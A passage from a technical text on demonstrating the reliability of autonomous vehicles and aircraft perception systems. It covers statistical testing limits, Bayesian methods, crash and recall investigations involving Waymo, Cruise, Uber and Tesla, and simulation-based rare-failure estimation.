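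A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix faults, then extrapolates. Butler and Finelli found that such models don't remove the need for excessive testing. Redundancy doesn't remove it either. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one program's failures also occur in the other, the joint rate is one in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse. To rule that out, testers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which would again take three billion hours. The problem is at least as serious for two networks trained on the same images, because both may misread the same haze.

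Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they name requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours as the immediate trigger for the work. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is

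*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. A system must run for about a billion hours without a failure before the chance of one in the next hour falls to one in a billion. Reaching that figure sooner requires a strong initial belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual sources of such evidence, such as a good development process, experience with earlier products and formal proof, and found none that could justify a number so small.

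### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to let assessors use such evidence without assuming more than they know. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before testing. Assessors often choose one because it makes the mathematics easy, and its shape may then determine much of the result. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε." The method then finds the distribution that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting this statement.

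The worst case is simple if the target rate *p* is higher than ε and testing reveals no failures. All of the assessor's confidence, *θ*, sits exactly at ε. The rest, 1 − *θ*, sits just above *p*, where the system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is

*θ*(1 − ε)^*n* / ( *θ*(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n* )

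The formula requires the following to claim, with 95% confidence, that a car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The prior statement is that the car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate.

| Confidence before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's mileage, but one who starts at 50% needs more than their full mileage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that relatively high prior confidence could bring the testing down to a feasible level.

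In the last row of the table, the assessor is confident enough beforehand to need no test driving, so the 90% itself has to be justified. Showing by testing alone that the fatality rate is below a tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles. Data audits, independent tests and proofs give reasons to trust a network, but there is no accepted way to convert them into a percentage confidence in a rate of one death in 900 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, accepts that relying on failure-free operation alone would require an infeasible amount of testing for the strictest requirements. It presents other verification evidence as a supplement to operational testing, not a replacement.

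The miles also have to resemble future operation, and the calculation above assumes that they are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption and add a second unknown, Λ, the probability that a trial fails if the one before it failed. For landings, Λ might be high because the next aircraft flies into the same fog bank. If Λ is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. At the same overall failure rate, these runs occur a tenth as often as single failures would, so supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 landings takes about 30,000 failure-free landings instead of 3,000.

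Driverless cars have already failed together. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, froze and blocked traffic in December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. The cars had not broken down, but every car in the affected streets met the same failure case at once. Uneventful miles with working lights, however many, would have provided almost no evidence about how the cars would behave in the outage.

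### Software updates and new cities

A failure rate applies to only one version of the software, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires testing to use the version that the reliability claim covers. Developers of driverless cars update their software every few weeks or months.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025 and 200 million at some point in February 2026, a pace of at least half a million miles a day. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, 200 million miles would show only that the rate is below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human average. At that pace the fleet would reach 275 million miles within about five months, but by then it would have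 run several versions of its driving system.

A software version that stays in service for eleven weeks would collect about 38 million miles. With no deaths, that mileage would show a rate below about 8 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's recall over school buses, described below, covers a period of this length. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall applies to software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November.

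After an update, an assessor could reasonably carry over some confidence from earlier mileage, since most of the software usually stays the same. If the old record gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is acceptable, and engineers are 80% sure that the update didn't make it worse, the new version starts with about 76% confidence. The 80% figure needs support, for example from rerunning the full set of tests and comparing the results condition by condition. Such confidence is harder to justify for a retrained network than for ordinary software, because retraining can change every weight.

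Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions instead of the software. For example, a car might cause 0.5 injuries per million miles in clear weather and 10 in fog. Its overall rate would be 0.55 in a city where 0.5% of its miles are foggy, and 0.98 in a city where 5% are. The company could not have predicted this increase from the first city's average alone. It could have done so with separate rates for fog and clear weather, provided that fog was the only difference between the cities.

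Insurers have to set a price in a new city before the fleet has a record there. Actuaries use credibility weighting, which averages the local record with the larger record from elsewhere and gives the local record more weight as it grows. This is reasonable for frequent claims because they accumulate quickly. But for a failure that happens once in ten million miles, the price would depend almost entirely on the record from other cities for a long time.

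### What driverless fleets have shown

The record for ordinary driving is now good. In 2024 and again in 2025, Kusano and colleagues, many of whom work for Waymo, compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both studies. Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used liability insurance claims instead of crash reports.

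| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Published crash rates, corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | All insured drivers in the same postal areas | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
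| The same study | 25.3 million | Newest cars with driver assistance | 86% and 90% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human rates for eleven types of crash | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |

In 2016, Paddock said in a RAND statement that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. She was right about deaths, but these results show a difference from human drivers in injuries so large that fewer miles were enough to support conclusions.

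How safe driverless cars appear depends on which drivers they are compared with. A national average includes rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers, so a city can't use it to judge how a driverless taxi compares with a sober professional. Di Lillo and colleagues removed some of these differences by using the newest human-driven cars as the comparison, and the driverless cars' advantage hardly shrank. Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers there, who do much the same job on the same streets.

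Comparing driverless cars with human drivers also requires counting the same kinds of crashes for both. Companies report even minor contacts by driverless cars, while many human drivers never call the police. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the miles companies reported in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The two rates aren't comparable, as the paper points out. The incidents include near misses and software anomalies, and some happened outside California, although the miles were all driven in the state.

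None of the results in the table is a crash rate for fog, heavy rain or a low sun. A breakdown by crash type doesn't provide one, because a collision at an intersection can happen in any weather. The numbers are also too small to divide much further. Di Lillo and colleagues' 92% reduction is based on two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. Treating the 26 as exact gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 99% for the reduction. This is convincing evidence of an overall reduction, but two claims are too few to compare clear days with foggy ones.

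More miles would help only slowly. If 1% of Waymo's first 200 million miles were in fog, its cars drove two million foggy miles. At the average human injury rate, that distance would produce about 1.5 injuries. The zero-failure rule requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, so even a perfect record over two million would not be enough. The true share of fog could be higher, or it could be lower, particularly if an operator withdraws its cars when visibility is poor. A fair comparison would also need the human injury rate in fog, which is probably higher than the average.

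In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding separated some conditions by matching crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles that happened in similar circumstances. The automated vehicles had lower odds of crashing in most circumstances, but their odds were about five times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk, and about twice as high when turning. This is a reason to examine low light more closely, but it is weak evidence about today's driverless taxis because the data included cars with driver assistance, had few crashes at dawn or dusk, and did not record how far the vehicles drove in each condition.

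Crash records can supply a rough substitute for that missing mileage. When another driver hits a car waiting at a red light, the car is there more or less by chance, so such crashes are a sample of where and when the fleet drives. If 10% of them happen in rain, perhaps 10% of the fleet's driving does too. If 25% of the crashes the fleet causes happen in rain, it causes crashes at about three times the rate in rain as in dry weather. The sample is biased because other drivers also hit stationary cars more often on wet roads, which makes the fleet's exposure to rain look larger and its crash rate in rain look lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses this method, called quasi-induced exposure, to compare driverless cars with a human baseline. Much of that paper compares the mix of crash types, which can reveal a weakness but not whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers.

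### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Investigating a single crash can show why a system failed, but not how often such failures happen. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, published its findings in 2019.

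The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but its response was held back by a one-second delay that Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

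The unstable labels were a model failure that a test on street scenes at night might have found. The other causes lay in the surrounding software and the requirements. Even if the network had labelled every pedestrian correctly, the system using those labels was not designed for people crossing there. The findings don't establish whether the training data contained too few people pushing bicycles.

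In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misidentified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. One camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked her. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay put after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

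Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the system got the person's position wrong and its response did not allow for that error. Ordinary driving produces almost no examples of a person trapped under a car, so this situation needs deliberate testing, probably in simulation or with dummies.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district documented Waymo cars driving past such buses. In November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026.

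Waymo says none of the incidents involved a collision, so they would not appear in crash rates or injury claims. The evidence came from cameras on the buses. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record and still repeatedly fail in a way that endangers children. The conditions were not rare either. Waymo told a local television station that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week.

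Waymo says it had updated its software by 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January, on a clear, dry morning. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

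Human error is established in that incident, but it is less clear why the car needed human input and why a wrong answer could override what its own sensors should have shown. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo and the school district met to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". That suggests Waymo wanted more examples of bus lights, but it doesn't establish that a lack of training data caused the violations. The recall describes cars that pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, so at least some of them had detected something. The recall's starting date points to the August release as the source of the defect. But Atlanta's count goes back to May, and if any of its incidents happened before August, that release can't be the whole explanation.

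On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

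We can judge that reply by the zero-failure rule. Eight months without a failure would be strong evidence if the cars had passed thousands of stopped buses in that time and somebody had checked each encounter. But schools close for the summer, and a citation requires a camera, a report and a police decision. Waymo could answer the question by reporting how many stopped buses its cars met with the current software and how many they passed illegally.

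### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Of these four cases, only Tesla's is about adverse visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver must watch the road and take over if necessary. Tesla added a function to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In March 2026, after a preliminary inquiry that began in October 2024, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of that function, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

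NHTSA had identified nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. The agency also found that FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024 and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

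The perception software missed a vehicle, and the monitor that should have detected the poor visibility either gave no warning or gave one too late. In the terms used for the runway detector, the system showed a wrong answer when it should have withheld one. It is still unknown whether the network had too few training images of glare or the cameras didn't record enough detail for any network to use. More training data could fix the first problem, but the second would require another sensor or a tighter ODD.

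The nine crashes can't be converted into a rate, because NHTSA has no published figure for how far these cars drove in fog or glare. NHTSA also suspects that nine is an undercount, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified consistently. Six more incidents are under review.

In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the missing information. It requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by weather. It also requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, at each known level of severity, and the time between the onset of poor visibility and the warning to the driver. Those answers would provide a severity curve for cars already on the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police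 cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

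## Simulation: searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

A fleet hardly ever encounters a camera fault in fog, but a simulator can produce one on demand. Testers use simulation to search for failures so that engineers can fix them, and to estimate how often failures will happen in service. These two purposes are easy to confuse. Because a search steers towards collisions, a collision in one out of five simulated encounters does not mean that one in five real encounters ends in a collision.

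### Adaptive stress testing

Finding some failure is often easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into a driverless car's lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent the crash. Engineers learn more from failures that might plausibly happen, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in one. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's change of course, and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulated world, the search tries to

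maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure

The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. In each run it does the following:

- It chooses a disturbance, lets the simulator advance by one step, and receives log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) as a reward.
- It repeats this until the run ends.
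- It then receives a fixed bonus if there was a failure. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which for aircraft is how close they came to each other.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so one disturbance with a probability of 1% receives a smaller penalty than two with a probability of 5% each. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000 feet.

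Lee and colleagues choose the disturbances with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. At each branch it prefers the choice with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average reward that followed the choice so far, *N* the number of visits to the branch, *n* the number of times the program made that choice, and *c* a constant. The second term favours choices that the program has rarely tried.

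### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They had only a compiled program and could not see its internal state. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so replaying them lets the search return to any point and lets engineers reproduce every failure it finds.

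Each two-aircraft search began with positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. A near mid-air collision meant that aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With three aircraft, it found one in 25 of the 100 encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time.

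Several collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received contradictory coordination messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

A variant of the method runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards the program when only one of them fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. After retraining a network, developers could use the same comparison to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

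The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In these experiments the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so no search could have found a collision caused by a faulty altimeter. When a search finds nothing, there may be no failure to find, or the search may have missed it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, points out that neither stress testing nor estimating failure probabilities gives a guarantee, because both may not cover every scenario.

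### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate *p* by plain simulation, testers draw conditions at random, run the system *N* times and count the failures. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the relative error of the result:

relative error = √( (1 − *p*) / (*N* *p*) ) ≈ 1 / √(*N* *p*)

For a failure rate of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, *N* is 100 million. At one second per run, this would take one processor more than three years. (The zero-failure rule needs only three million runs, but it shows that the rate is below one in a million without measuring it.)

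Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of conditions *x* in operation and *q*(*x*) their probability in the simulation, then

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*x*ᵢ) *F*(*x*ᵢ), with *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *F*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it does not. Suppose the runway detector fails on 10% of images with a low sun in haze and never fails otherwise. Such images make up one in 100,000, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. If the testers give half of 2,000 simulated images a low sun in haze, each of those has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. About 100 of them will fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

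The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a single test can still mislead. Suppose the detector also fails on one ordinary image in a million, so that the true rate is two in a million. The 1,000 ordinary images in the test will almost certainly include no failure, and the testers will report half the true rate, with a calculated error of 10% that doesn't account for the missed failures. About one test in a thousand will include a failure on an ordinary image, and because such an image has a weight of 2, that test will report a rate of about one in a thousand. These rare overestimates raise the average to the true rate.

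### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't require testers to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It approaches the failure through a series of less serious events, each contained in the one before, and multiplies their probabilities:

*P*(*F*) = *P*(*F*₁) × *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × *P*(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁)

Suppose the runway detector fails when it places a corner more than 10 pixels from its true position. The program starts with 10,000 random images and keeps the 1,000 with the largest errors. The smallest error among these sets the threshold for the first event. The program then generates more images with errors above that threshold, keeps the worst tenth, and repeats these steps until the threshold reaches 10 pixels. The thresholds below are invented.

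| Stage | Corner error above | Share of the previous stage | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 pixels | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 pixels | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.0 pixels | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 4.7 pixels | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 7.0 pixels | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 10.0 pixels | 0.1 | 1 in a million |

Six stages of 10,000 runs total 60,000 runs, or 55,000 if each stage after the first reuses 1,000 runs from the previous stage. Plain simulation with 60,000 runs would have a 94% chance of producing no failures.

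The program generates new images with errors above a threshold using a Markov chain, a sequence in which each sample is a random modification of the last. It takes one of the images it kept and changes the conditions slightly, for example by thickening the haze. It favours changes that lead to more probable conditions and rejects any that bring the error below the threshold. Successive images are therefore similar and provide less information than independent ones.

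Zuev's formula gives a relative error of 3% for one stage of 10,000 independent runs and about 7% for six such stages together. If the correlated runs in each of the last five stages are only as informative as 2,500 independent runs, the total error rises to about 14%. Using 100 million plain runs would give a smaller error but take more than a thousand times the work.

The method works only if small errors lead the search towards large ones. When the detector is almost as confident about a parallel taxiway as about the runway, a slight tilt can make the corner error jump from under a pixel to hundreds of pixels. A search that follows the corner error would probably find the failures in haze and miss this one. Testers could run it again using the difference between the two confidences instead, but they would have to suspect the problem already. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal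 and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses systems with several separate kinds of failure, and describes replacing the Markov chain with importance sampling at each stage.

### Accelerated driving tests

On the road, a simulated run consists of many moments, and at each one the surrounding drivers can do different things. The weight of a run is then a product over all the moments *k*:

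*W* = Π *P*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ) / *q*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ)

where *s*ₖ is the traffic situation and *u*ₖ what the other vehicles do. Suppose a neighbouring car would naturally cut in dangerously once in 10,000 moments, and the testers raise this to one in ten. A moment in which it cuts in multiplies the weight by 1/1,000, and a moment in which it doesn't multiplies it by 1.11. After 50 uneventful moments the weight is about 190, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. It therefore helps to alter as few moments as possible.

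In *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues claimed to have accelerated driving tests by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That would reduce the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated to between 2,750 and 275,000. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), a real car drove on an urban and a highway test track among virtual vehicles controlled by neural networks. To train these networks, the researchers kept the dangerous moments and discarded the long stretches in which everybody drives as expected. *TeraSim* (2025) builds the method into a simulator and claims the same speed-up.

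Members of the same group described a fuller version in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). They calculate how dangerous each nearby vehicle is at each moment. For each manoeuvre the vehicle could make, they multiply the probability of the manoeuvre by the probability that it leads to a crash, and they add up the results. They then alter the behaviour of only the most dangerous vehicle.

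The crash probability in this calculation comes from a model of human driving, because the testers treat the driverless car as a black box. If the car has a weakness that no human driver has, such as stopping for a shadow, the calculation may rate the situation that triggers it as harmless. The test would then rarely produce that situation, and the estimate would usually be too low, as in the example of the ordinary images. The group's text describes a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour, so such situations could still come up. But the printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, so its probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

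Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, the software crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. The test also revealed unexpected faults. In one small roundabout, the software sometimes froze when another car edged in. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

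This is good evidence that the method finds failures, but weaker evidence that it can measure how often rare ones occur, because the crashes here were frequent enough to measure with plain simulation. At one crash every 332 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough for a relative error of 10%. The simulations covered only sunny or cloudy weather in daylight. The group bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the true position of every object. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by errors in the networks that interpret camera and lidar data, and those are the networks whose training data most needs verifying.

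The same programme includes a set of fixed scenarios, similar to a driving licence test. For a car cutting in, the group extracted 11,701 recorded examples to find realistic distances and speeds. It then chose 36 test cases, with more of them in situations that require harder braking to avoid a crash. A system that passes them all is certified at 95% confidence. That figure depends on the assumption that a system that passes one case would also pass all the similar cases around it. A fault like the one in the roundabout, which depends on the exact position of two cars, would violate that assumption.

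### Dependence on the assumed probabilities

Every estimate in this section depends on the probabilities that a model assigns to the conditions. Lee and colleagues reproduce results that show how much this matters, giving the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter for one version of ACAS X and one of TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters.

| Set of encounters | Number | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
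|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

The probability for ACAS X is more than 100 times as high in the last row as in the first, although the software is the same. Statistical error can't explain this, so the difference must come from the encounters. The comparison between the two systems is more robust, since ACAS X does better on all three sets of encounters.

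Assumptions about how often conditions occur together can matter as much as how often each one occurs. If 1% of images show haze and 0.1% show a low sun ahead, and the two are independent, one image in 100,000 shows both. But haze often forms overnight and lingers after sunrise. If it is five times as common when the sun is low, the combination occurs once in 20,000 images, and the failure rate from this cause is five times as high. Stefani and colleagues describe a method by Höhndorf and colleagues that combines subset simulation with vine copulas, which model how several quantities vary together. Modeling this dependence may require measuring correlations for each pair of parameters, which takes a lot of data when the conditions are rare.

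In the driving tests, the probabilities of human error are the most uncertain. Liu and colleagues let each simulated driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors, by a factor of up to two per round, until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. After this adjustment, the simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but it is weak evidence because the adjustment was designed to produce such a match.

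Even if a simulation matched the recorded crash rate of human drivers perfectly, it could still get the driverless car's crash rate wrong. Three human crashes per million miles could come from 30 dangerous situations per million miles in which human drivers crash 10% of the time, or from 300 in which they crash 1% of the time. A driverless car that crashes in 5% of dangerous situations would have 1.5 crashes per million miles in the first case and 15 in the second. Comparing simulated and recorded near misses would help distinguish the two cases, because the second has about ten times as many.

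### Simulated and recorded results for the same model

The most useful check on a simulator is to run the same model on recorded scenes and on simulated copies of them, then compare the results scene by scene. The overall failure rates can match even when the model fails on different scenes. Suppose it fails on 50 of 1,000 recorded scenes and on 50 of the copies, but only five scenes cause failures in both versions. Chance alone would produce two or three. The simulator then predicts the failure rate well in this sample but is almost useless for finding the scenes that cause failures.

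Few of the comparisons described so far meet this standard. Agnihotri and colleagues ran the same networks on artificial and recorded weather, but they compared scores over whole data sets, and the two sets of images showed different streets. The conflicting results from removing Pittsburgh from the training data came from different models, so they don't settle whether testing on re-rendered scenes can miss a performance loss that is measurable on recorded ones.

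Liu and colleagues also put Autoware in a real car on the track they had simulated. They report a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulation, but no crash rate. The other cars were still virtual and the perception software still bypassed, so the comparison mainly tests whether the simulator models the car's own movement correctly. In a separate trial, a Tesla passed ten physical tests with a dummy car and a dummy child. Autoware had failed the same two kinds of test in simulation, but the Tesla results can't be used to check the simulator because the Tesla runs a different driving system.

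### World models

Liu and colleagues name two main gaps between simulation and reality: the sensor data, including images, and the behaviour of simulated people. They suggest that world models could help with both. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes develop. Given a few frames and an instruction, such as "the car ahead brakes in heavy snow", it generates frames that might follow. The group mentions Nvidia's Cosmos as a world model that could supply whole driving systems with sensor data, but considers the gaps far from closed.

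A world model can generate rare scenes without an engineer building them by hand, which makes it attractive for finding failures. It is harder to use for estimating how often those failures occur. Importance sampling requires *P*(*x*), the real probability of each scene, and generating a scene on request doesn't reveal that probability. If a tester requests 1,000 scenes of a child running out of fog and the car fails in 30, the failure rate for those scenes is 3%, but the tester also needs to know how often such scenes occur in real driving to estimate how often the car would fail this way.

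The world model also learns least about the rare conditions that testers most need to simulate. If its training recordings contain almost no dense fog, it may generate fog that looks convincing but leaves distant objects too sharp. The image generator used in the proofs about a taxiing aircraft has the same limitation. Training a world model on the same recordings as the driving system is particularly risky, because both may lack experience of the same conditions.

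### Training on synthetic images of rare conditions

Once a search has found a weakness, such as poor performance in haze, developers can generate more images of that condition and retrain the network. The network may then learn to handle real haze, or it may learn only the peculiarities of simulated haze. The score on test images from the same simulator rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

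Taori and colleagues found that techniques including training on altered images mostly failed to help, which is a reason for caution. But their photographs did not mainly show bad weather, so the result may not hold for haze.

A developer can find out whether synthetic images of haze help a particular network by training three versions. The first uses only the original images, the second adds 5,000 synthetic images of haze, and the third adds 5,000 recorded images of ordinary conditions, to show how much any extra data would help. The developer then tests all three on the same recorded images of haze, taken from flights that were not used for training or for designing the simulator. The synthetic images are useful if the version trained on them outperforms both others by more than the usual variation between retrained copies. That version should also do no worse in clear weather.

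### Validating a simulator for conditions hardly ever recorded

A single simulated failure needs little validation. Even with a crude simulator, the failure is real if engineers can reproduce it on a test track or in a recording. Estimating a failure probability requires more validation, because the estimate depends on all the simulated scenes and their frequencies.

However, a rough estimate of the failure rate is enough for a rare condition. Suppose engineers record 59 approaches into a low sun in haze, take one image from each and rebuild it in the simulator. If the network either succeeds on both versions or fails on both in every pair, they can be 95% confident that the results differ in fewer than 5% of such images. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the rate at which the results differ, so if the simulated rate is 2%, the real one is below 7%. The condition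 occurs in one image in 100,000, so it adds less than 0.7 failures per million images to the overall rate. Collecting 59 such approaches is feasible if pilots go looking for them.

This calculation requires a reliable figure for how often the condition occurs, which airport weather records might supply. The simulated images must also vary as much as real ones. A rebuilt scene copies its layout from the recording, so it tests how well the simulator draws haze and glare but not whether the simulator would generate such a scene on its own.

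When nobody has recorded a combination of conditions, such as a cracked lens in fog with a low sun, engineers can validate the simulation of each condition separately. They can photograph test patterns through cracked lenses, measure contrast in a fog chamber and compare both results with the simulator's output. They then need evidence that the simulator combines the conditions correctly. One way to get it is to set up a combination that the simulator's designers have not seen, such as a cracked lens in the fog chamber, and record the simulator's prediction before taking the measurement.

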